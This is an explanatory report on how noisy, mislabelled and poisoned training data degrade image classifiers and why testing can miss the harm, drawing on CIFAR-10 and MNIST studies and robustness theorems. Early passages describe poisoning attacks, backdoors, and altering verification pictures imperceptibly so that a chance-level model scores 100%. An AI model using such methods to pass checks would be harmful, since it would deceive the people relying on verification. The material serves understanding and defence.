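# How noisy, mislabelled and poisoned training data damage an image classifier, and why verification can miss the damage

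## Three kinds of bad training data and the checks a model must pass

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "car" or "frog". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their rules from thousands of labelled pictures, so flaws in those examples can become flaws in the classifier. Before putting a network to use, developers test it on labelled pictures that they kept out of training, and they are supposed to reject it if it scores badly.

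Testing a model usually reveals the damage done by bad training data, but the test has weak points. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (2022), Tao, Feng and colleagues trained a network on pictures with randomly drawn labels. It classified 9.8% of ordinary test pictures correctly, about what guessing among ten labels would give. They then altered those pictures to bring out the right answers, too slightly for a person to notice, and the network scored 100%. Someone who saw only the second score would have approved the network.

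### From pictures to a deployed model

Much of the research on this subject uses CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes, cars, birds and cats, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives 3,072 numbers. It combines them with its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and outputs a probability for each class. The class with the highest probability is the network's answer.

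Training consists of adjusting the parameters to make a quantity called the loss small. For a single picture, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the picture's label: about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. *Standard training* minimises the average loss over the training pictures as they stand:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

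Here $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ its label, $n$ the number of pictures and $\theta$ the parameters. The procedure takes the pictures in small batches, and after each batch it adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The default set-up of Tao and colleagues uses batches of 128 pictures and 110 passes through the training set, or roughly 43,000 adjustments.

Training treats every label as correct. If a picture of a car is labelled "cat", training lowers the loss by raising the probability of "cat". A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that a model works. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard networks on pictures with random labels. The networks learned the training set without a single error but did no better than chance on new pictures. *Benign interpolation and Occam's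 razor* (2026) still discusses this result as part of the puzzle of why networks generalise at all. In practice, evidence that a model is fit to use has to come from pictures outside the training set.

Engineers have built a stage of the work around that need. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a survey of ways to show that a learned component is safe enough for its job, divide development into four stages:

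- **Data management** covers collecting, cleaning and labelling the pictures. It produces the training data and, independently of them, the verification data.
- **Model learning** covers the choice of a type of network and a loss, and the training itself.
- **Model verification** compares the finished model with its stated requirements. If the model fails, the developers go back to the data or to the training.
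- **Model deployment** puts the model into a working system, where people monitor and update it.

A model's requirements come from the system that uses it. In Ashmore and colleagues' example, the requirements for a road-sign classifier follow from what a self-driving car must do on British roads. A *substandard model* is one that doesn't meet the requirements of its intended use, whatever its measured score. Tao and colleagues imagine an industrial user who demands 99.9% accuracy. Even their network trained on clean data, which reaches 94.4%, would be substandard for that user.

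In this report, "verification" without an adjective means testing. Developers also run frequent small tests during training to tune the training procedure, which they call validation. Some researchers try to prove mathematically that a network has a certain property, which is called formal verification. Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence (2020), in *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning*, list such proofs and testing as separate steps of the verification stage.

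### What can be wrong with a training set

A damaged camera sensor may produce static instead of pictures. If nobody checks the files, they enter the training set as *random-pixel data*, images of pure noise that each have the label of the picture that should have been there. The pixels then contain no information about the label.

Careless annotation causes *label noise*, in which the images are fine but some labels are wrong. The errors may be random, with every wrong label equally likely, or systematic, as when annotators repeatedly mistake one breed of dog for another. In the extreme case of their experiment, Tao and colleagues replaced every label with one drawn at random. With ten classes, a random label is still correct one time in ten, so they describe the data as having 90% noisy labels.

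The third kind of bad training data is *poisoned images*, which are correctly labelled training pictures with small changes designed to mislead the training procedure and lower the network's accuracy on clean pictures. Many developers gather pictures from the internet and then label them carefully, so a hostile contributor can't choose the labels but fully controls the pictures he uploads. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on.

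Tao and colleagues print samples from a clean training set and from three spoiled versions of it. One of the samples is a car.

| Training set | What a person sees | Label | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | A car | car | Nothing |
| Random-pixel | Coloured static | car | The whole image |
| Mislabelled | The same car | cat | The label |
| Poisoned | What looks like the same car | car | Fine detail of the image |

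Someone looking through these sets would notice the static immediately, and would notice the car labelled "cat" with a little attention. They would miss the poisoned car, because the picture looks normal and the label is correct.

The security literature uses "poisoning" more broadly. Vassilev and colleagues apply it to any attack on the training stage, including attacks that lower overall accuracy, through altered pictures or deliberately wrong labels, and attacks on a few chosen pictures. It also covers backdoors, where planted examples produce a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. We therefore can't predict a model's behaviour just from knowing that its training data was poisoned. The poisoned images in the table are an attack on overall accuracy.

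### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

The standard check is *clean accuracy*, the share of unaltered verification pictures that the model classifies correctly. A model with a clean accuracy of 9.8% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures classifies about 980 of them correctly. The *natural risk* is one minus the clean accuracy, which is the share of unaltered pictures that the model gets wrong.

A stricter check measures how many of the model's correct answers stay correct when a tester deliberately alters the pictures. The tester must first set a limit on the changes, called the *perturbation budget* and written ε. A common choice for small colour pictures is 8/255. Computers usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so under this limit every pixel in a black-and-white photograph could become lighter or darker by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. A mid-grey of 128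 could become anything from 120 to 136. In a colour picture, the limit applies separately to each red, green and blue value, and all 3,072 values can change at once, each in its own direction.

The budget has to be small because the check assumes that an allowed change leaves the right answer the same, so a changed picture of a car must still show a car. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that with a budget of more than half the brightness range, an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could then tell the pictures apart.

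An *adversarial example* is a picture that the model misclassifies after a change within the budget, although it classified the original correctly. An attack searches for one by calculating how the loss responds to each colour value and shifting every value slightly in the direction that raises the loss. It repeats this several times, bringing any value that has left the budget back within it.

*Robust accuracy* is the share of pictures that the model still classifies correctly under the worst change within the budget. A picture that the model already gets wrong counts as a failure, since leaving it alone is one of the allowed changes. Tao and colleagues state the relation in terms of risks; in terms of accuracies it reads

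$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times s,$$

where $s$ is the share of correctly classified pictures that no allowed change can spoil. Robust accuracy can therefore never exceed clean accuracy.

Robust accuracy depends on the worst attack possible within the budget, and an attack that fails on a picture does not show that every attack would fail. Accuracy measured under a particular attack is therefore only an upper estimate of robust accuracy. One of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. Under attacks with the same budget, its accuracy was 56.1% with one step, 50.0% with seven and 45.8% with twenty. A tester who stopped after the one-step attack would have overstated the robust accuracy by at least ten points, and even 45.8% may be too high.

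Those figures come from a network that had undergone *adversarial training*, which fits the worst perturbed version of each picture in place of the picture itself:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

$\delta_i$ is the change that raises the loss on picture $i$ the most, and the condition under "max" keeps the change to every colour value within the budget. In practice, an attack approximates $\delta_i$ at each training step, so this training takes a lot of computation.

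Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. In Tao and colleagues' experiments on clean CIFAR-10 data, a network with standard training reached 94.4% clean accuracy and 0% under attack. The same type of network with adversarial training reached 84.1% clean accuracy, about ten points lower, but kept about 62% of that accuracy under attack, scoring 52.0%. Whether this is a good trade depends on how likely anyone is to tamper with the pictures the system will receive.

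### Damage to the model and what a check can reveal

That pair of networks also shows that how training affected a model is a separate question from whether a given check reveals the effect, which depends on what the check measures and which pictures it uses. A tester who looks only at clean accuracy will prefer the standard network and have no hint that tiny changes to the pictures can overturn every one of its right answers. The randomly labelled network from the beginning is almost as badly damaged as possible, yet a properly run clean-accuracy check exposes the damage immediately.

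Heavy damage is in fact usually easy to find. Tao and colleagues trained the same type of network on each of the spoiled CIFAR-10 sets, and on clean verification pictures the three results scored between 8.6% and 11.1%, close to the 10% that guessing would give. No sensible requirement would let such models through. Vassilev and colleagues say much the same of poisoning aimed at general accuracy, which ordinary performance figures usually reveal because the drop is so large. The cases to worry about are therefore narrower than "the training data were bad". Damage can stay hidden when at least one of these conditions holds:

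1. Only part of the training data is bad, and the rest is enough to carry the model past the required score.
2. The verification data have the same flaw as the training data.
3. Someone has altered the verification pictures so that the model's mistakes no longer show up in the score.
4. The check measures something other than what the bad data damaged.

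## Training on random pixels

A network can reach a low training error even when every training image consists of random pixels, but only by *memorisation*, which means fitting each image individually without learning a rule that applies to new ones.

### How a network fits noise

Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks can do this. Alongside their runs with random labels, they altered the CIFAR-10 images in three ways and trained on the results:

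- **Shuffled pixels.** They drew one random rearrangement of the pixel positions and applied it to every image, in the training set and the test set alike.
- **Random pixels.** They drew a new rearrangement for each image.
- **Gaussian noise.** They threw the images away and drew every pixel value at random from a bell curve with the mean and variance of the original dataset.

Only the Gaussian version makes the images completely unrelated to their labels. Applying the same shuffle to every image loses no information, since anyone who knew the rearrangement could undo it. But it scatters neighbouring pixels, which makes the images harder to learn for a convolutional network, the usual type for pictures, because such a network relies on small local patterns. Shuffling each image differently destroys all shapes but probably leaves a weak clue in the colours, since a scrambled picture of a ship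 still contains the blue of the sea.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small version of Inception, a convolutional network, with the same settings they used for real photographs. They switched off the common safeguards against memorisation, such as random cropping. The network reached zero training error even on Gaussian noise.

The size of the network makes this less surprising. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network needs only $2n+d$ weights to reproduce any list of answers to $n$ inputs of $d$ numbers each. They cropped the pictures to 28 by 28 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so $d$ is 2,352, and for 50,000 pictures the formula gives 102,352 weights. Their Inception network had 1,649,402 parameters, about sixteen times as many. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist in a two-layer network, while the experiment showed that standard training finds such weights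 in the Inception network.

The network also began to fit the noise images sooner than real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because noise images differ from one another more than photographs of the same class do. Two photographs of an airplane against a blue sky can have nearly the same pixel values. If random labelling makes one a "cat" and the other a "truck", the network has to separate two almost identical inputs. Two noise images differ at almost every pixel, so the network can more easily give each its own label.

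### Why the network fails on real photographs

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in a photograph but not in static. Training on static includes nothing like a photograph, so it doesn't control how the network classifies one. As a result, Tao and colleagues' random-pixel network was one of the three that scored close to 10% on clean pictures.

The score should be near 10% because the class names are interchangeable when the images are pure noise. Swapping the names of two classes throughout the training set gives another, equally likely training set. Over many training runs, each of the ten answers to a given photograph is therefore equally likely, and on average one in ten is right. A single network may score slightly above or below 10% because photographs of one class resemble each other, so it tends to give many of them the same answer, which may be right or wrong.

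### When only part of the data is noise

A fault is unlikely to destroy every image. More often, a few images are static, or noise covers pictures that are still recognisable. The simplest result is that the network has fewer useful examples. If static replaces one CIFAR-10 training picture in ten, 45,000 good ones remain, which is plenty. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues, 2026) reports about 92% clean accuracy for networks trained on 45,000 pictures, with the other 5,000 set aside for validation. A network trained with 5,000 static images would also have to memorise them. If noise images do lie far from photographs, memorising them should change the network's answers to photographs very little, though neither group tested this.

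Random pixels in the training images do surprisingly little harm until they replace nearly the whole image. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) replaced each pixel of each training image with a random grey value with probability $p$, kept the labels, and tested on clean images. They used small fully connected networks, in which every pixel feeds into every unit of the first layer, and three collections of 28-by-28 grey images showing handwritten digits, clothing and Japanese characters. At $p = 0.75$ a person can hardly recognise the training images, but the networks classified 80–90% of clean digits correctly. At $p = 0.8$ accuracy was about 70% or better on all three collections. It fell to chance only as $p$ came close to 1.

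This works because averaging over many images cancels the noise and leaves the picture. With about 5,400 training images per class and $p = 0.8$, the average of a class's noisy images is the clean average at a fifth of the contrast, on a uniform grey background. The random error in each pixel of that average is less than 1% of the brightness range. If the clean averages of two classes differ by 30% of the range at some pixel, the noisy averages still differ by 6%, far more than the error.

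Tahmassebpur and colleagues show mathematically that a very wide network trained on heavily corrupted images comes down to a comparison with these averages. It assigns a new image $x$ to the class $i$ with the largest score

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k\,(\bar{x}^{\,i}_k-\bar{x}_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the value of pixel $k$, $\bar{x}^{\,i}_k$ is the average of that pixel over the clean images of class $i$, and $\bar{x}_k$ is its average over all classes. The strength of this signal relative to the noise grows as

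$$(1-p)^2\, d\,\frac{N}{C},$$

with $N$ training images in $C$ classes. More images or larger images can make up for a lot of noise, but at $p = 1$ the expression is zero however many images there are. In the researchers' experiments, real networks followed the rule closely when noise had replaced more than about 90% of the pixels, and departed from it below that.

These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on photographs. The digits are centred and all the same way up, so their class averages still look like digits. Cars in photographs vary in colour and face different directions, so their average is a blur. Tahmassebpur and colleagues say that the accuracy depends on how much the class averages differ, and they do not claim such robustness for every dataset.

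### Noise that makes a network more tolerant

A network trained only on clean pictures often fails on noisy ones, and including some noise in training can prevent this. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network, ResNet-18, on versions of CIFAR-10 with noise in 0% to 100% of the pictures, with ten runs for each setting. Their strongest "salt-and-pepper" noise turns a fifth of the pixels black or white. Networks trained only on clean pictures correctly classified about 25% of test pictures with this noise. When 10 to 20% of the training pictures had the noise, the figure rose to about 91%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from around 92% to around 91%. Heavy blur reduced accuracy on clean pictures far more when it covered much of the training set.

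This trade-off may be less favourable than it looks, because the test pictures had exactly the kind of noise that the networks had trained on. Several entries in the paper's reference list also look like unfilled placeholders, which is a reason to want a second team to repeat the work.

A broader test gave less encouraging results. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, Dai and Berleant (2021) took three networks already trained on other pictures and trained them further on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, either clean or corrupted. They then tested each network on 69 sets of 500 pictures, one clean and 68 with various mixtures of noise and rotation. The table compares training on clean pictures with training on pictures that all had mild Gaussian noise.

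| Network | Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Mean over the 69 sets | Worst of the 69 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Clean | 92.1% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| AlexNet | Noisy | 90.9% | 89.6% | 87.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Clean | 91.2% | 88.6% | 85.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Noisy | 82.4% | 82.0% | 81.7% |
| VGG-19 | Clean | 94.9% | 91.1% | 86.4% |
| VGG-19 | Noisy | 92.5% | 89.8% | 85.2% |

All three networks lost accuracy on clean pictures, and only AlexNet's average accuracy rose. ResNet-50's scores on its best and worst sets differed by less than one point, but they were consistently lower than those of the version trained on clean pictures. VGG-19 did best with a mixture of Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise, which left its mean almost unchanged and raised its worst score to 88.9%. With 500 pictures in each set, differences of about a point mean little. The nine-point drop in ResNet-50's clean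 accuracy is too large to dismiss, although the tiny training set may have contributed as much as the noise.

The amount of noise matters as well as the kind. When Tahmassebpur and colleagues also added noise to the test digits, the best amount of training noise was close to the amount in the test. For clean test images, clean training images were best. Developers who expect noisy inputs therefore have a reason to add similar noise to the training set. Accidental noise has not been matched to the inputs the system will receive, so it may lower accuracy on clean images without bringing any benefit.

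### Noise that gives away the label

Noise can also depend on the class, unlike in the cases so far. Suppose one camera photographs all the ships and another all the trucks. Any trace that a camera leaves in its pictures then predicts the label, so a network can score well by recognising the camera. If the ship camera breaks and produces only static, the network can learn to label static as "ship". It then fits those images without memorising each one, but it will also label static from any other broken camera as "ship".

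*Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task* (Jackson, Bonner and colleagues, 2020) describes an industrial case of this kind. The task was to use slight differences in the printing of the batch code under a shampoo bottle to tell which of two manufacturers had made it. In the original data, the two manufacturers' bottles had been photographed with different cameras. To study the problem under controlled conditions, the researchers collected 3,090 new pictures with five phone cameras, using each camera equally often for both manufacturers. They then left chosen combinations of camera and manufacturer out of the training set, and always tested on a balanced set.

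When the training set included every combination of camera and manufacturer, a ResNet34 network classified 97.4% of the test pictures correctly. When all training pictures of one manufacturer's bottles came from an iPhone or a Samsung and all those of the other's came from a Huawei or a Redmi, accuracy fell to 50.5%, no better than chance. Four other networks scored between 50.5% and 57.3% after the same training. A shortage of pictures does not explain the drop, because a training set of about the same size, in which two cameras had each photographed both manufacturers' bottles, gave 95.7%. The network trained on that set also worked well on pictures from cameras that were not in its training data.

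The failed network's answers show that it had learned to identify cameras instead of manufacturers. It assigned every iPhone and Samsung picture to the first manufacturer and nearly every Huawei and Redmi picture to the second. On pictures from the fifth camera, which was not in its training set, it guessed. In a separate test, ResNet34 correctly identified the camera used for 99.9% of the pictures, and it learned to do so faster than it learned to tell the manufacturers apart.

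By elimination, Jackson and colleagues suspect that the cue came from the sharpening and compression that phones apply to their pictures, though they call this inconclusive. It was probably not sensor noise in the strict sense, which is each sensor's fixed pattern of slightly uneven pixels that forensic analysts use to trace photographs to cameras. Networks that had learned to recognise the cameras from the left halves of pictures still recognised them from the right halves, where that pattern is different. Whatever the source, a network can learn to classify by any faint texture that goes with one class.

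### How the damage shows

Training error is no help here, because a network can reduce it to zero by memorising random pixels or by recognising which camera took each image. Measuring accuracy on clean data and looking at the images both reveal much more, though not the same things.

| Training data | Clean accuracy | Looking at the images |
|---|---|---|
| All static | Near chance | Obvious from the first picture |
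| Some static | Slightly lower if enough good pictures remain | Obvious once someone opens a static file |
| Noise over real pictures | From hardly lower to much lower | Visible if the noise is strong |
| Camera traces tied to a class | Near chance if the cameras are balanced, high if they are not | Every picture looks normal |

A person checking images by eye has to look at enough of them to find rare static. If one file in a hundred is static, someone who opens 300 at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. People can also overestimate the harm when they judge images by eye, as with the digits that were barely legible but still trained a usable network.

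The camera case is the most likely to pass verification. If the verification pictures had come from the same cameras in the same arrangement, a network that only recognised cameras would have scored almost perfectly. Jackson and colleagues detected the fault because their test set was balanced, and identified it because they knew which camera had taken each picture and broke the results down by camera.

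## Training on wrong labels

Wrong labels leave the pictures intact, so a network can still learn what photographs look like, and it can also learn to classify them if most labels are right. Clean accuracy then measures only part of the harm, because a network that memorises a wrong label may misclassify pictures very close to ones it classifies correctly.

### Entirely random labels

When Zhang and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label, their small Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 9.78% on the test set. Four other networks gave similar results. All the figures below come from training without the usual safeguards against memorisation.

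| Network | Training accuracy, true labels | Clean accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Clean accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 100% | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
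| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

There was little sign during training that the labels were meaningless. Zhang and colleagues didn't have to change any settings, and training took longer only by a small constant factor.

The result also holds on the much larger ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. After Zhang and colleagues randomised the labels, a full-size Inception network fitted 95.20% of them, and it still fitted about 90% with the usual safeguards switched on. On CIFAR-10, weight decay, which penalises large parameters, did not stop Inception or the fully connected networks from fitting random labels perfectly. AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit them, so a safeguard may help in a particular case, but developers can't rely on it.

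A network trained on random labels still learns something about the pictures, even though it can't classify them. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) studied the first layer, which responds to small patches of the picture. They found that its weights came to vary along the patches' principal components, the patterns along which patches vary most. They proved that this happens on average when the inputs follow a bell-curve distribution, and they also observed it on CIFAR-10. It happens with true labels too, probably because a patch of three by three pixels gives almost no information about whether the picture shows a cat or a truck.

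Training on random labels can speed up or slow down later training. Maennel and colleagues trained a VGG16 network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, then trained it further on 25,000 other pictures. In one set-up, the second round went faster than training from scratch, whether its labels were true or random. In another, with different starting weights and a different number of random classes, it went more slowly because the later layers had specialised in the first set of labels. When the second round used true labels, the final accuracy was lower than from scratch in both set-ups.

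### Some wrong labels among many right ones

Few real training sets are this bad, so Zhang and colleagues also tried partial corruption. They replaced each CIFAR-10 label with a random one with probability $p$. A random label is right one time in ten, so the share of wrong labels is $0.9p$, or 45% when $p = 0.5$. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, but their clean accuracy fell steadily as $p$ rose, down to 10%, the accuracy of random guessing.

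A network can memorise thousands of wrong labels and still classify new pictures better than chance. Suppose 15 training pictures closely resemble a new one and show the same kind of object, and each has a 20% chance of a wrong label. The wrong labels will outnumber the right ones only about once in 240 such cases. A network that predicts the majority label among similar training pictures, except on the mislabelled pictures themselves, would fit every training label. It would still be nearly always right about new pictures, because a new picture almost never exactly matches a training picture.

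Statisticians call this *benign overfitting*. It is less clear why training finds a benign solution among all those that fit the data. Many researchers answer that training favours the simplest one. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* objects that this explanation is incomplete, because classical theorems link the simplicity of a whole class of models to accuracy on new data, and no comparable theorem exists for the simplicity of a single model.

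*Benign Overfitting in Classification* (Wen, Teng and Zhang, 2022) reports that a ResNet overfits benignly on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. A developer therefore can't assume that a large network will tolerate a given share of wrong labels just because a similar network did so on another dataset.

The pattern of the errors matters as much as their number. If 40% of labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong and the errors are uniform, 60% of cat pictures still have the label "cat" and only about 4% have each wrong label, so the correct label is by far the most common. Systematic errors can make a wrong label the most common one with far fewer mistakes. If annotators give 60% of the pictures in one class the label of another, only 6% of all labels are wrong (assuming equal classes), but a network that learns the most common label will get that whole class wrong and lose ten percentage points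 of accuracy on correctly labelled pictures. If the same annotators labelled the verification pictures, the verification score would hide much of this loss.

### Wrong answers close to ordinary pictures

Benign overfitting is about pictures that nobody has tampered with. But an attacker can nudge a picture towards a mislabelled training picture, where the network outputs the wrong label it has memorised. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues prove in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) that, under certain conditions, most pictures are vulnerable to this attack. Their theorem concerns *adversarial error* (one minus robust accuracy) and applies to any model that fits its training labels perfectly, not just neural networks.

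Picture the data as $k$ clusters. Each cluster consists of all the pictures within a distance $\rho$ of some central point, where distance can mean the largest difference in any colour value. The theorem requires three things of the clusters:

- Together they contain at least a share $c_1$ of the pictures that the model will meet.
- Each of them contains at least a share $c_2/k$, where $c_2$ is at most $c_1$.
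- All the pictures in a cluster truly belong to the same class.

Someone then draws $m$ training pictures at random, and each label has an independent chance $\eta$ of being wrong. If

$$m \ \ge\ \frac{k}{\eta\, c_2}\,\ln\frac{k}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model that fits all $m$ labels has an adversarial error of at least $c_1$ when the perturbation budget is $2\rho$.

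Take 100 clusters with $c_1 = c_2 = 0.9$, 1% wrong labels and a failure probability $\delta$ of 0.05. The theorem then needs

$$m \ \ge\ \frac{100}{0.01 \times 0.9}\,\ln\frac{100}{0.05} \ \approx\ 11{,}111 \times 7.6 \ \approx\ 84{,}500$$

training pictures. Each cluster contains 0.9% of the pictures, so about 760 of the 84,500 fall into it, and on average 7.6 of those have wrong labels. The chance that a particular cluster has no wrong label at all is about one in 2,000. With 100 clusters, the chance that at least one of them escapes is at most 5%.

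If every cluster contains a mislabelled picture, the model gets at least one picture in each cluster wrong. Any two pictures in a cluster are at most $2\rho$ apart, so an attacker who can change a picture by up to $2\rho$ can turn any picture in the cluster into the mislabelled one. At least 90% of all pictures are therefore vulnerable. Clean accuracy may still be close to 100%, because the model need only be wrong at about 845 exact points.

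The number of wrong labels matters more here than their share. If 10% of the labels are wrong, 8,450 pictures are enough, and about 845 of them again have wrong labels. A large training set with a low error rate can therefore be as exposed as a small one with a high rate.

### Where the theorem applies

The theorem does not cover a model that leaves some wrong labels unfitted. A related result suggests that a fit can be harmful without being exact, as long as it is close, and that a loose fit is not harmful. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, study models that predict a number instead of a class, so random errors in the training values take the place of wrong labels. In one simulation, they drew 80 noisy points from a known curve and fitted a smooth curve to them. They then moved the fitted curve, only at those 80 points, to within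 a chosen distance of each noisy value.

| Fitted curve | Median loss, no attack | Median loss, inputs shifted by up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Moved to within about 0.9 of each noisy value | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Moved to within 0.3 of each noisy value | 0.072 | 0.489 |

The inputs ranged from −2 to 2, so the shifts were small. Without an attack, the three curves were equally good. Under attack, the closest fit was three times as bad as the smooth curve. Peng and Yang prove that any method that fits the noise closely suffers this kind of loss. More data can make it worse, because more noisy points then lie within the attacker's reach.

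The assumptions about clusters are harder to accept than the assumption of a perfect fit. In *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) call them extremely strong and see no clear reason why such clusters should exist even in standard image collections. They also offer evidence against the requirement that each cluster belong to a single class. Sanyal worked on the earlier theorem too, so this is partly self-criticism.

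Their replacement needs neither single-class clusters nor a minimum share for each. Choose any bounded region that contains a share $\mu$ of the pictures, and let $N$ be the number of balls needed to cover it, each with a radius of half the perturbation budget. If

$$m \ \ge\ \frac{8N}{\mu\,\eta}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model that fits all the labels has an adversarial error of at least $\mu/4$. With the numbers from the earlier example, this comes to about 737,000 pictures and a guaranteed error of 22.5%. The new law is weaker than the old theorem in this case, but it applies to far more kinds of data.

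Both results require unrealistically small clusters. For the usual budget of 8/255, two pictures in the same cluster may differ by at most 8 brightness steps in each of their 3,072 colour values. Photographs of two different red cars differ by much more than that, so a cluster would have to consist of near-duplicates, and an ordinary collection would need an enormous number of clusters. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 grey pixels, has 60,000 training pictures. Paleka and Sanyal estimated that their law would need about $10^{784}$ for a budget of 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

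Peng and Yang's result has the same limitation. In their analysis, a method that fits the noise closely stops improving with more data once the attacker's budget reaches about $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is how many numbers each contains. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images this is about 0.996, nearly the whole brightness range. The true threshold may be much lower, because the formula leaves out constant factors and real photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images. Even so, neither theory predicts much harm from small changes to real photographs.

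A better proof can't remove the problem without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal give an example with points spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions. Whatever the share of wrong labels, some model can fit $1.01^d$ of these points with an adversarial error that shrinks towards zero as $d$ grows. For $d = 3{,}072$, $1.01^d$ is about 19 trillion. If wrong labels harm real networks trained on only 50,000 images, the reason must be the data or the way networks learn.

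### What happens in real networks

Wrong labels can make real networks more vulnerable to adversarial attack. Sanyal and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task. They made 4,000 training pictures by adding random noise to either one MNIST picture of a "0" or one of a "1", then swapped some of the labels. When the noise was weak, the pictures in each class were almost identical, so the network could not memorise the wrong labels. Its error on new pictures stayed low, with or without an attack. When the noise was strong, the pictures differed enough for the network to memorise each label. For some shares of wrong labels, it then made almost no errors on new pictures, but its error under attack jumped. This suggests that wrong labels make a network more vulnerable only when it fits them.

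Sanyal and colleagues also found that, in the network's last layer before the output, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training pictures, as the theorem suggests. The network learned the correctly labelled pictures first. After 20 training steps it classified them well, and there were far fewer adversarial examples than after 160 steps, when it had also fitted the wrong labels. Stopping training early may therefore limit the damage, but a developer has to decide when to stop.

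The pattern held on the full MNIST dataset, where a convolutional network's adversarial error rose sharply with the share of random labels while its ordinary error grew much more slowly. For CIFAR-10, Paleka and Sanyal read their figures from curves in the published version of the earlier study. Adversarial error was 80% at a budget of 0.004 when the noise rate was 10%, and at a budget of only 0.001 when the noise rate was 70%. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.004 is about one of 255 brightness steps, and a change of 0.001 is too small to store in an ordinary image file.

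The effect is visible only at such small budgets. At the usual budget of 8/255, the standard network that Tao and colleagues trained on clean CIFAR-10 data already had a robust accuracy of 0%, so wrong labels could not have lowered it further. A developer who measures robustness only at that budget will not notice the effect of wrong labels on a network with standard training.

The CIFAR-10 figures do not fit the law. If the pictures varied in only $k$ independent directions, the law would imply $(0.004/0.001)^k \approx 0.7/0.1$, which gives a $k$ of about 1.4, far too low for any collection of photographs. Paleka and Sanyal conclude that networks have a tendency of their own that makes wrong labels more harmful than necessary. They suggest that when a network fits a wrong label, the region it misclassifies is narrow among realistic pictures but widens just beyond them. New photographs would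 then rarely fall into that region, but a small unnatural change could push many of them in. This remains a conjecture, which they illustrate with a simple two-dimensional example.

A linear model shows how the harm can spread far beyond the mislabelled examples. Such a model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, study linear models with more weights than training examples, choosing the smallest weights that fit the data exactly. If $\hat\theta$ is the list of weights and $\alpha$ the greatest length of an allowed change to the input, then

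$$\text{adversarial risk} \ \ge\ \alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta\|^2 + \text{standard risk}.$$

Risk here means average squared error. The model can fit the noise by putting weight on many directions in which the inputs hardly vary. These extra weights barely change its predictions on ordinary inputs, so the standard risk can shrink to zero as the data grow. But an attacker can move the input along those directions, which makes the adversarial risk grow without limit. Without noise in the training values, the fitted weight vector is at most as long as the true one, and the adversarial risk does not grow in this way. Hao and Zhang extend the result to a simplified type of two-layer network, but not to the deep networks people use for photographs.

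*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports evidence for a similar conclusion from three common image classifiers trained on Caltech101, a collection of photographs of objects, with between 20% and 100% of the labels random. Networks usually rely mainly on broad shapes and gradual shading, which small changes can't easily disturb. As the share of random labels rose, the networks relied more evenly on broad patterns and fine detail. The thesis interprets this as greater use of *non-robust features*, patterns that predict the label but can be reversed by a change too small for people to notice. The experiment didn't measure how often attacks succeeded, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

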